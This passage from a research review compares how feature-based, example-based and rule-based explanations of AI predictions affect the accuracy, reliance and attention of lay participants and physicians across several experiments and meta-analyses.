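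These analyses covered five groups, three outcomes and two properties of the prediction (its confidence and its correctness). That makes about 30 possible interactions, and one or two of them would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Chae and colleagues also found a gain from counterfactuals in a loan task, so the idea is worth testing again, but neither experiment establishes it.

In Cau and Spano's experiment, people found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP bars (p = 0.015), whereas in Silva and colleagues' experiment, counterfactuals received the highest rating of all. The format may explain the difference. Silva and colleagues used one sentence, while Cau and Spano used a table of three altered applications with eleven attributes each. Twelve of Cau and Spano's participants called the anchors useful and easy to understand, but another twelve saw no reasoning behind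 them. One participant noted that some rules contained more information than others, which made the choice harder.

### The pull of the AI's confidence

In the loan experiment, the AI's stated confidence affected reliance much more than any explanation did. The table shows how many of the 240 people who saw the AI followed each prediction.

| AI's prediction | Confidence | Correct? | People who followed it |
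|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | High | Yes | 90.4% |
| Reject | High | Yes | 85.4% |
| Accept | High | No | 85.4% |
| Reject | High | No | 72.9% |
| Accept | Low | No | 72.1% |
| Accept | Low | Yes | 71.2% |
| Accept | Low | Yes | 56.2% |
| Reject | Low | Yes | 44.2% |

On average, people followed 84% of the AI's confident predictions and 61% of the others. In the planned test, high confidence multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 3.4 (p < 0.01). It also made the task feel slightly easier (3.3 versus 3.7 on a seven-point difficulty scale).

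Relying on the AI's confidence was a bad strategy with these applications. The AI was right on two of the four where it was confident and on three of the four where it was not. People followed 77% of its wrong predictions and 69% of its right ones. Their accuracy averaged 52%, about ten points lower than if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

The stock experiment had a similar problem. The AI was right in about 65% of the analysed decisions where its confidence was low, but only 50% where it was high. In both experiments, a participant who sensibly gave more weight to confident predictions would have relied on the AI in the wrong cases.

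The percentages were also easy to misread. Low confidence meant anything from 9% to 43% for loans and from 12% to 55% for stocks. The loan scores measured the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 100, not its chance of being right. Someone who read 9% as the chance of being right would have good reason to choose the other of the two answers. Some people who rejected correct low-confidence predictions may therefore have been responding reasonably to a misleading number.

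The AI's confidence also affected how people used the explanations. In both the loan and the stock experiments, participants ranked the parts of the screen by how much they had helped. When the AI was confident, they ranked the explanation last, below the prediction and confidence. When it was uncertain, loan participants ranked the explanation about equal to the prediction and confidence, while stock participants still ranked it last. A high confidence score may therefore discourage people from studying the explanation when a wrong prediction would be most persuasive.

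The experiments gave conflicting results on whether the AI's confidence affects which kind of explanation works better. With stocks, features and rules seemed to work better when the AI was confident. With loans, Cau and Spano found no significant interaction between confidence and the kind of explanation for accuracy, reliance or perceived difficulty. With digits, examples and captions did harm in the high-confidence condition.

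### Examples, features and rules across the five tasks

None of the five experiments shows that examples, features or rules make decisions more accurate overall than the AI's prediction alone. They do suggest that the three kinds affect people differently.

Examples can make a wrong answer convincing. The clearest case is the digit experiment, which has weaknesses but agrees with two other experiments, on birds and insulin, in which examples made people more likely to follow advice. The effect seems strongest when people can see a likeness at a glance. Examples had little effect when people had to compare rows of numbers, as with stock indicators and loan applications. However, the stock and loan experiments did not show the neighbours' true outcomes, which in theory should be the most helpful feature of examples.

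Feature-based explanations had the least consistent effects. Highlighting features made people agree less with a confident AI in the digit and review tasks. In the stock task, SHAP scores were associated with better decisions when the AI was confident and worse ones when it was not. The results showed no condition in which features reliably helped, and even the favourable stock result came from a comparison with people who did unusually badly.

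Rules neither helped nor misled people much. Three experiments, by Cau and Spano, Alufaisan and colleagues, and Chae and colleagues, found no significant gain in accuracy from anchors. Decision trees did no better on the everyday questions, and in the stock task, people shown a rule were as likely to follow a confident wrong prediction as a right one.

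## Think-aloud and timing studies of how people use explanations

The decision experiments record what people decided, but researchers mostly have to guess how people used the explanation. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they decide, so researchers can hear why they accept or reject a prediction. Timing studies measure how long people take to decide, which gives some idea of how much of an explanation they read.

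### Twenty-six people thinking aloud

Chen and colleagues chose 26 people from 237 volunteers. Half used nine facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly work hours, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. The other half read short online biographies and guessed whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

After five practice cases with feedback, participants judged 16 cases without the AI, then the same 16 with its predictions. Eight predictions came with LIME scores and the other eight with the two nearest neighbours, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true outcome. Participants thought aloud only in the second round.

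| Accuracy | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone, on the same cases | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person and AI, with features | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person and AI, with examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With examples, people were more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone, in both tasks. The paper's counts also show where the advantage came from. Combining the two tasks gives these results:

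| Share of final decisions that were correct | Person alone | With features | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| AI wrong | 44% | 21% | 44% |

People decided better with example-based than with feature-based explanations only when the AI was wrong, making 34 correct decisions out of 78 with examples and 16 out of 78 with features. When the AI was right, they made 114 correct decisions out of 130 with either kind. Examples let people benefit from the AI's correct predictions without being misled by its wrong ones, but did not make them better at spotting errors than they had been alone.

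### Three routes to overriding the AI

From the recordings, Chen and colleagues identified three routes by which people came to reject a prediction.

Some participants already had a strong view of the outcome. One ignored the AI's prediction about a truck driver because they thought hauling goods was hard work and paid well. Participants with a weaker view studied the explanation for longer, and usually followed the AI if they found nothing wrong. One of them spent a long time on the feature scores for an unfamiliar occupation, found nothing unbelievable and accepted the prediction.

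Others disagreed about the features. With LIME, they objected to a score or pointed out a word that the highlights had missed. In one biography the highlights marked "university" but not "adjunct", and a participant concluded that the person was not really a professor. With examples, people asked whether the neighbours were truly similar and which differences mattered, and they sometimes learned something new. One participant had guessed "psychologist", then noticed that a neighbour's biography mentioned an organisation involved in teaching, and switched to "teacher".

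People also overrode the AI when they saw signs that it was unreliable. The clearest sign was a wrong prediction for a neighbouring example. A few participants noticed when the feature scores pointed about equally in both directions, and some distrusted predictions that seemed to depend on gender.

The routes overlap, and any of them can lead people to wrongly override the AI. In six decisions with feature-based explanations, the AI and the participant's earlier answer were both right but the participant's final answer was wrong, mainly because they objected to a detail of the explanation, such as the exact size of a score. This never happened in the 88 comparable decisions with example-based explanations.

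### When the AI is wrong about both neighbours

The third route accounts for most of the advantage of examples. The table combines the two tasks and shows how often people's final decisions were correct, depending on how the AI had done on the two neighbours:

| AI's predictions for the neighbours | Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | Correct decisions when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 | No such cases |
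| One wrong | 5 of 22 | 27 of 37 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 | 87 of 93 |

In this study, whenever both neighbours were wrong, the AI's prediction was also wrong. People nearly always acted on this warning. Most felt more confident in their own view and began to explain why the AI had gone wrong. In one biography task, the AI predicted "teacher", but both neighbours were professors, and all three biographies mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. The participant correctly rejected the prediction.

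The warning even helped people who had been wrong themselves. In six decisions in the income task, the person's first answer and the AI were both wrong, and the AI had also misjudged both neighbours. In five of the six, the participant checked that the neighbours really were similar, then overrode both the AI and their own judgement to reach the correct answer.

When the examples did not include two wrong neighbours, people caught only 14 of the AI's other 55 mistakes (25%), not much better than the 21% they caught with features. The benefit of examples therefore seems to depend on showing the true outcomes, as the theory about knowledge of the task implies. This may also explain why examples did worse in other studies. Casolin and colleagues showed neighbours without labels, and Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin used only neighbours that the model had classified correctly,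 so participants in neither study could have been warned by wrong neighbours.

However, a bank would not need a person to use the warning. In the income task, a program that rejected the AI's prediction whenever both neighbours were wrong, and accepted it otherwise, would have been right 75% of the time. The participants were right 71% of the time, even though they could also draw on their own knowledge.

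### How highlights disrupted people's judgement

In 18 decisions, participants who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong prediction after seeing a feature-based explanation. In eight of these, participants said they had only a weak view and deferred to the AI. In six, participants found the explanation reasonable, though some had considered only part of it. In the other four, all from the biography task, participants disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but followed the AI anyway.

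The layout was part of the problem. The highlights lay on top of the biography, so people saw the words the AI had selected before forming a view. One participant described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading the text, and another complained that the highlights made them "think less". The neighbours appeared separately, so participants could read the biography first and ignore the neighbours if they already felt sure.

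Interpreting the scores also required a kind of judgement that people rarely make. Most people have some idea whether occupation affects income, but not whether its score should be 0.10 or 0.15. Participants instead thought about combinations of features, which a single bar or coloured word does not represent. For example, they inferred a person's career stage from age, education and occupation.

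Yet participants could have used the feature scores to spot likely mistakes. Chen and colleagues identified the explanations in which the scores for and against the prediction nearly cancelled out. The AI was wrong in 41 of these 64 decisions, compared with 37 of the other 144. Participants rarely commented on the balance, and they caught 9 of the 41 mistakes that came with balanced scores, a rate little better than the 7 of 37 they caught among the rest. A plain confidence figure might have conveyed the same information better, and some participants asked for one.

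Participants' preferences did not reflect the difference in accuracy. Eleven preferred features, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Of the eleven who preferred features, seven had done better with examples. Some of them liked the highlights because they guided attention and made scanning faster, but this could also keep someone from reading the case properly.

### How much weight the result can bear

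The statistical evidence is modest, and Chen and colleagues call their own tests exploratory. Compared with working alone, examples improved accuracy significantly on biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite on income (p = 0.07). The researchers did not test examples directly against features. In a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent, the overall difference between the two was 9 points, with a margin of error of about 9. When the AI was wrong, the difference was 23 points, with a margin of about 14, so that result is more convincing.

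The study also had no condition in which people saw predictions without explanations. People caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with feature-based explanations than they did working alone, but they might have done just as badly if they had seen only the predictions. The recordings suggest that the highlights caused some of the missed mistakes, but they don't show how many.

The AI's deliberately high error rate also affects the results. If the AI had been wrong only as often as on its test data, and people had kept the same success rates on right and wrong predictions, their accuracy with examples would be 80.7% on income and 75.8% on biographies. The AI alone would score 80.8% and 75.4%, so the gain over the AI would almost disappear. People would still do better with examples than with features, which would give about 73% accuracy in both tasks. However, both neighbours would be wrong in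 only about one case in sixteen, and people might stop looking for such a rare warning.

The participants were also unusual in that nearly three quarters had a graduate degree, and the same share had used machine learning often or considered themselves experts. Such people may find it obvious that an AI that misjudged two similar cases could be wrong about the current one. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of background, but a sample of 26 people with mostly similar backgrounds was very unlikely to reveal one.

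They also suggest that examples are particularly helpful to people who know little about the task. The five participants who scored lowest on their own improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But people chosen for their low scores tend to do better next time by chance alone. Their 52.5% was also still ten percentage points below what they would have scored by accepting every prediction.

### What thinking aloud changes

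Thinking aloud might change how people do a task. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. They assigned 640 people to think aloud while solving arithmetic puzzles and 60 to work without being asked to speak. On the same puzzles, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the other group 53%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group took about seven seconds longer per puzzle, but both groups found the same puzzles easy and hard.

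This is reassuring about the method in general, but less so about Chen and colleagues' version. The puzzle solvers only had to say whatever came to mind, whereas Chen and colleagues told participants they were especially interested in the reasons for each guess, and a researcher on a video call prompted anyone who fell silent. People who have to give reasons may look for the answer that is easiest to justify instead of the one they think most likely, and "the AI got both of these wrong" is an easy reason to give.

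The bigger difficulty is that thinking aloud about an explanation forces people to look at it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people might engage less when they are not thinking aloud, especially if little is at stake, and that some of the effects might then disappear.

### Explanations that people barely read

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), an online study, shows that people may pay little attention to explanations when no researcher is listening. It analysed decisions by 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, first alone and then with the suggestion of an AI that was right on 11 of them (73%). Some participants saw no explanation. The rest saw feature importance in one of three formats: highlighting in the table of student data, a bar chart, or a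 written text.

Half of the final decisions took less than 5.9 seconds, and 45% took less than five. One written explanation reproduced in the paper is more than 200 words long and would take most people about a minute to read.

In the second round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The test was harsh, because the instruction appeared with the easiest student in the set. Every participant had already chosen the right answer for that student, and the AI agreed. The researchers concluded that people had taken the task seriously but saw no need to read an explanation of something they already believed.

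Participants spent about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before seeing the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after, so even a brief look helped somewhat. But they would have scored slightly higher by always following the AI.

Slower decisions were not more accurate. People were right in 75.1% of final decisions that took under two seconds and 66.8% of those that took over twenty. People probably spent longer on harder cases, so this difference doesn't mean that reading explanations does harm.

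### Time spent and changing one's mind

When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant switched 42.9% of the time. The formats that took longest also went with the most switching:

| Format | Time for the final decision, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | × 1.9 | No clear change |
| Bar chart | × 3.2 | × 4.9 |
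| Written text | × 4.0 | × 6.5 |

After accounting for explanation format, the analysis found no significant relation between time spent on the final decision and switching. The data therefore do not establish that spending longer on an explanation makes people change their minds. However, people were significantly less likely to change their minds when they had spent longer on their first decision.

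Part of the difference in switching between formats may also come from differences in the AI suggestions. Spillner and colleagues collected the data on highlighting and on no explanation in a first round, using suggestions they had fixed in advance. They tested the bar charts and texts in a second round, using a real model. The estimates are also imprecise, and the plausible range for the written text runs from 2 to 22 times the odds.

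More switching did not mean better judgement. Across all formats, people switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Among those who read the written text, people with no experience of AI accepted 76.7% of the AI's corrections when they were right and 73.3% when they were wrong. People with AI experience accepted 51.1% and 36.9% respectively. The paper did not test these subgroup differences, but they are a reason for caution in generalising from Chen and colleagues' participants, nearly all of whom had some experience with machine learning.

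### Time and attention for examples and rules

Spillner and colleagues used only feature-based explanations, but two small studies with doctors give some idea of how much attention the other kinds receive. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), two doctors thought aloud while judging whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on SHAP scores and more than 30 on a decision tree that could be read as if-then rules. This contradicts the idea that rules take the least effort, although a tree takes longer to read than an anchor with two conditions, and the doctors were talking throughout.

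Eye-tracking records what people look at without requiring them to talk. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked on a screen that showed treatment advice with four explanations at once. Allowing for the size of each explanation, the doctors looked at similar training cases about six times as much as expected by chance, and at feature importance about three times as much. Yet they rated the training cases the least useful of the four, at 1.4 out of 4, so the time people spend looking at an explanation evidently does not show how useful they find it.

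### Carrying the results over to ordinary use

How people use extra material depends heavily on the setting. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tried out a fact-checking task in think-aloud sessions with no time limit. Participants often became so absorbed in the source documents that they neglected the AI's output, and the researchers had to change the task and add a time limit. The paper cites an earlier study in which people had to click on links to see an AI's sources and opened any of them only 22–28% of the time.

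When the AI was wrong about two neighbours, hurried readers may be more likely to notice that warning than to take in most other explanations. They only need to compare two predictions with two outcomes, which takes a few seconds. People also slow down when the AI contradicts them, so an officer who expects Carla to repay and sees the prediction "default" has a reason to look at her neighbours.

A loan officer who already expects an applicant to default has much less reason to examine the explanation when the AI predicts the same. Spillner and colleagues' participants reversed an answer that the AI had just confirmed in only 0.68% of cases. In Chen and colleagues' income task, participants rejected a prediction that matched their earlier answer in 11 of 141 decisions, or 8%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues' participants often did not remember their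 earlier answers and so had less reason to defend them. But across both of Chen and colleagues' tasks, ten of the correct decisions made with examples came from cases where the AI's prediction and the person's first answer were both wrong. If participants had hurried and missed all ten, accuracy with examples would have been 66% instead of 71%.

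## Studies with doctors and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers with little knowledge of the task, and professionals might use explanations differently. If feature scores help only people who can compare them with what they already know, a radiologist should gain more from them than a layperson. Professionals may also hold firmer opinions, so any explanation would influence them less. Almost all the experiments that compare kinds of explanation among professionals are in medicine.

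### Highlighted regions against a typical X-ray

In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared feature-based and example-based explanations among 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of the physicians were residents, meaning doctors still in specialist training.

Each physician diagnosed eight real chest X-rays, each with a short note on the patient's history. They opened the X-ray first, then saw advice from "ChestAId", which the researchers described as an AI about as good as experts in the field. The AI was simulated, and radiologists had prepared its advice and explanations. For each physician, the researchers chose two of the eight cases at random and gave wrong advice on them.

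One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice, which is a feature-based explanation without scores. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the diagnosis the AI had suggested, with a statement that the AI had found it similar to the X-ray being diagnosed. This example was a prototype rather than a nearest neighbour, and it always supported the AI's answer.

| | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
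|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Physicians who saw boxes were clearly more accurate than those who saw typical X-rays when the advice was right (p < 0.001). Both groups did badly when it was wrong, and the small difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39). Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so that comparison is imprecise. In a rough calculation that treats every diagnosis as independent, the true difference could be anywhere from 11 points in favour of the typical X-rays to 6 points in favour of the boxes.

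Across all eight cases, physicians were right 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with typical X-rays. The AI was right 75% of the time, so neither group clearly beat it. Chen and colleagues had found that example-based explanations helped more than feature-based ones, using examples that could reveal the AI's mistakes.

Two of the eight X-rays account for about half of the boxes' advantage when the advice was right. One showed a broken rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with a typical X-ray. The other showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. For that one, 97% were correct with a box and 80% with a typical X-ray. Without these two, the advantage shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7. A box shows a physician where to look for a thin fracture line, which an X-ray of another patient's broken rib can't do. Feature-based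 explanations may therefore help most when the hard part is finding something, which doesn't seem to be the difficulty in a loan application with a few lines of figures.

The radiologists also drew the boxes by hand. Software such as LIME or Grad-CAM often marks regions less precisely, so a real system might not produce the same advantage.

### Faster agreement

The study had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether the boxes helped doctors or the typical X-rays hindered them. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Prinster and colleagues cite, suggests that the boxes helped. Physicians who were not radiologists made better decisions when the advice came with marked X-rays than when it came without an explanation, but the experiment tested only correct advice.

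Prinster and colleagues suspect that the boxes worked by making physicians quicker to agree. They measured "simple trust", defined as how closely a physician's diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the time spent considering it. Simple trust was higher with boxes whether the advice was right or wrong, so they warn that boxes could increase over-reliance. But simple trust also rises when physicians consider the advice more quickly, even if they agree no more often. A box takes less time to look at than a second X-ray, and physicians with boxes spent about 17% less time on the advice after adjusting for other differences. The accuracy figures don't establish that boxes led more physicians to accept wrong advice.

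Physicians didn't seem to notice any of this. They rated the advice about equally useful with both explanations and were about equally confident in their diagnoses.

Expertise made some difference, but not the one the theory predicts. When the AI's advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes only if its stated confidence was low, while the other physicians did so only if it was high. The researchers also used tighter boxes and more typical images when confidence was high, so the pattern may come from the quality of the explanations as much as from the stated percentage.

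On a usefulness scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice about 1.2 points above incorrect advice, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians.

### Predicting diabetes in pregnancy

Du and colleagues tested a real model that uses five facts about a pregnant woman, including her age, weight and family history, to predict whether she will develop gestational diabetes. The participants were 19 obstetricians, two midwives and four dietitians. Most of the participants had never used a computerised decision aid. Each judged four real patients from a Dublin maternity hospital. The model was right about two and wrong about two, and participants did not know how accurate it was.

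They first estimated each patient's risk as a percentage, then saw the prediction ("high risk" or "low risk") with an explanation and gave a second estimate. For two patients the explanation was a chart of SHAP scores with a short text. For the other two it was the most similar past patient whose outcome matched the prediction. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

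weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

"High risk" counts as 100% and "low risk" as 0%. An obstetrician who goes from 40% to 70% after seeing "high risk" has moved 30 of the 60 points to 100%, which gives a weight of 0.5.

The weight of advice did not differ detectably between SHAP scores and similar patients (p = 0.775). With either explanation, it was not detectably higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. When shown similar patients, people moved slightly further towards wrong predictions than towards right ones, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.206).

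The examples made it hard to spot an error because the past patient's outcome always matched the model's prediction. Even a wrong prediction came with a real patient who seemed to confirm it. Unlike with the neighbours in Chen and colleagues' study, people could not learn from these examples that the model had erred on a similar case. One obstetrician objected to seeing a single past patient and wanted a large group of similar patients instead.

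The study is also small, and it had no group that saw predictions without explanations. Du and colleagues conclude that both explanations had a substantial impact, because people moved significantly towards the advice, but the prediction alone might have moved them just as far.

Nor did professional knowledge give participants a common standard for checking the model. For one patient, their first estimates ranged from 10% to 90%.

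Ten participants preferred SHAP scores, one preferred the similar patient, twelve wanted both and two wanted neither. But those who preferred SHAP scores did not follow the advice significantly more when they saw the scores. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a review of what health professionals want from AI, likewise found that their most common concern was the features behind a prediction, which came up in 11 studies. Some also asked for similar cases.

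### Doctors and laypeople diagnosing skin disease

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the same types of display on laypeople and doctors. The 623 laypeople judged whether a photographed mole was harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for a photographed skin condition. All the photographs showed real patients, and the predictions came from trained models. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each layperson saw and on about 9.5 of the 12 each physician saw.

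Everyone who had AI advice saw the prediction and the AI's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the same label as the prediction, or text written by a language model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the AI's advice was added. For physicians, it counts only the diagnosis they listed first.

| Display | Laypeople, all images | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Physicians |
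|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

The order for physicians is the reverse of the order for laypeople, but the overall differences between displays were not significant in either group, so this does not show that explanations help novices and hinder experts. Among physicians, heatmaps and similar images were only 0.6 points apart, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. The experiment had roughly 38 physicians per display, split between two workflows.

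For laypeople, similar images raised accuracy slightly more than heatmaps did when the AI was right and lowered it slightly more when the AI was wrong. Casolin and colleagues found a similar pattern with birds, but the differences here are too small to strengthen that finding much.

### Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice

Xu and colleagues report that the AI's wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw, and conclude that expertise protected them. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

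The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy only slightly. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Prinster and colleagues' physicians do not look well protected either. They were right on only about a quarter of the X-rays with wrong advice, though nobody measured how they would have done alone.

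The study also compared the physicians with 320 medical students doing the same task. It classed people as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right, and found a larger share of deferential people among the students (p = 0.037). But someone who ignored the AI and couldn't diagnose the images it got wrong would also count as deferential, so the difference may partly reflect physicians' greater knowledge of skin disease.

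Under-reliance was probably the bigger problem for the physicians. With the AI's help, their top-ranked diagnosis was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right about four times in five. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without ranking it first. None of the explanations detectably increased the weight they gave the suggestion, compared with seeing the prediction alone.

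### Explanations added to a prediction

A study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. Ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with explanations based on prototypes. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second improvement was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without, which the average doesn't show. Such differences matter to a hospital that has to choose one display for all its staff.

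Results in medicine are similarly mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. The review counted anything meant to clarify the AI's advice as an explanation, so these totals don't show how feature-based, example-based and rule-based explanations compare.

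Part of the variation may come from whether the explanation is as correct as the advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations in a clinical setting and found that they helped when their correctness matched that of the advice. People made worse decisions when right advice came with a largely incorrect explanation, and a correct explanation misled them into agreeing with wrong advice. An explanation can correctly point to something in the image and still support the wrong diagnosis.

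Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, tested more kinds of explanation than the other medical studies. Medical professionals approved or rejected prescriptions using a mock-up of their normal software, with an AI that was sometimes wrong. They saw no explanation, an explanation of the single recommendation, an example, a counterfactual, or an account of the AI's general behaviour. The researchers warn that explanations of any kind can lead to over-reliance. The study mainly measured the trust that participants reported, not the accuracy of their decisions.

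### Rules, lending and systems in daily use

There is almost no evidence on whether rules help professionals decide, for example whether a loan officer or a physician would use an anchor to catch an error. None of the medical experiments above that measured accuracy or weight of advice included an if-then rule. The closest was the decision tree that Bergomi and colleagues showed to two doctors.

Outside medicine, no experiment seems to have set one kind of explanation against another with working professionals such as loan officers or fraud analysts.

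No study appears to have observed a deployed system that offered its users more than one kind of explanation. The medical experiments used real images or patient records, but no patient's treatment depended on the answers. On intensive care, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that hospitals have not adopted any of the AI systems that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They attribute this to concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts make decisions.

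Their own research was closer to daily work. They interviewed six intensive-care teams on the job, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they used prototype screens to work through complex sepsis cases. One screen combined a risk prediction with how often doctors had chosen the same plan for similar patients. The physicians valued information that fitted the decision they were making and added to what they already knew.

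Time is likely to matter more in a hospital or a bank than in an experiment. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) reports that practitioners interviewed by Naiseh and colleagues worried that AI tools would add to their workload, and wanted more guidance on interpreting the explanations. The four-second difference between boxes and typical X-rays would add up to nearly seven minutes over 100 patients.

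## Pooled results and why the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues found that people made better decisions with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones. Prinster and colleagues found the reverse, and most other experiments showed no clear difference. Pooling the experiments gives an estimate of the average effect, and differences in their designs may explain why the results vary.

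### The meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines many experiments and gives more weight to the precise ones. Because tasks differ, it first puts every result on a common scale:

effect size = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

If people's scores on a task have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.10 is a gain of 1.5 points.

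Two meta-analyses pooled experiments on explanations of AI predictions. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) narrowed 393 records to nine articles. Haag (2026) did a similar search and found three times as many. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 9 | 27 |
| Prediction with explanation against prediction alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
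| Comparisons behind this figure | 11 | 68 |
| Prediction with explanation against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Comparisons behind this figure | 33 | 38 |

With a standard deviation of 15 points, Haag's figures imply that people perform about 8 points better with an explained prediction than alone, and about 1.4 points better than with an unexplained prediction. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

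Even the 1.4 points may be too high. Haag rated the 33 studies in those articles for risk of bias, using a standard checklist that covers such things as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The effect of adding an explanation was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06).

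Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked a broader question in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, describes 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023. On average, according to MIT Sloan, people working with an AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. About half of the results involved explanations, and decisions were not significantly better in those than in the rest. This is weaker evidence on explanations than the other two meta-analyses provide, because results with and without explanations can come from different tasks and AIs.

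### Whether pooling can separate the three kinds

Only Haag's meta-analysis compares kinds of explanation. The effect relative to a prediction alone was 0.11 for features (0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). These effects do not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), although only the one for features differs significantly from zero. A rough calculation from the intervals puts features 0.04 ahead of examples, with a margin of error of about 0.22. On a task with a standard deviation of 15 points, features could be 4 points better than examples or nearly 3 points worse.

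No pooled figure exists for rule-based explanations, because Haag counted anchors, which are rules, as counterfactuals. Schemmer and colleagues included the anchor experiments and the insulin rules but did not compare kinds of explanation. They also counted some displays of the AI's confidence as explanations, whereas Haag put these in the comparison group.

Both meta-analyses also excluded experiments in which the same person worked under several conditions, because what people learn in one condition can affect the next. That rule is reasonable, but it excludes the stock-trading experiment and Chen and colleagues' study, which has the best result for examples.

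Haag estimates that 50% of the variation between results is not due to chance. Leaving out the five most extreme of the 68 comparisons reduces this to 15% and leaves the average almost unchanged at 0.10. Dropping extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, but here only five account for most of the disagreement.

### The most that an explanation could add

An explanation may fail because people use it badly, or because there was little to gain in the first place. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman, offers a way to tell these apart. It starts from an ideal user, who knows exactly how often each kind of case leads to each outcome and always picks the answer with the best expected score. The most that better use of the case could add is

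value = ideal user's score after seeing the case − ideal user's score knowing only how common each outcome is

At Carla's invented bank, 30% of applicants default. An officer who knew only this would predict repayment for everyone and be right 70% of the time. An ideal user who saw each application would predict default only where its probability is above 50%, which is true of the 3.84% of applicants with a short time in the job, a large loan and savings of up to £20,000. This raises accuracy to 71.3%, a gain of 1.3 points. Real officers could gain more than that from an explanation only if they started out less accurate than someone who predicted repayment for everyone. An experiment measuring accuracy at this bank would therefore be close to pointless, whichever kind of explanation it tested.

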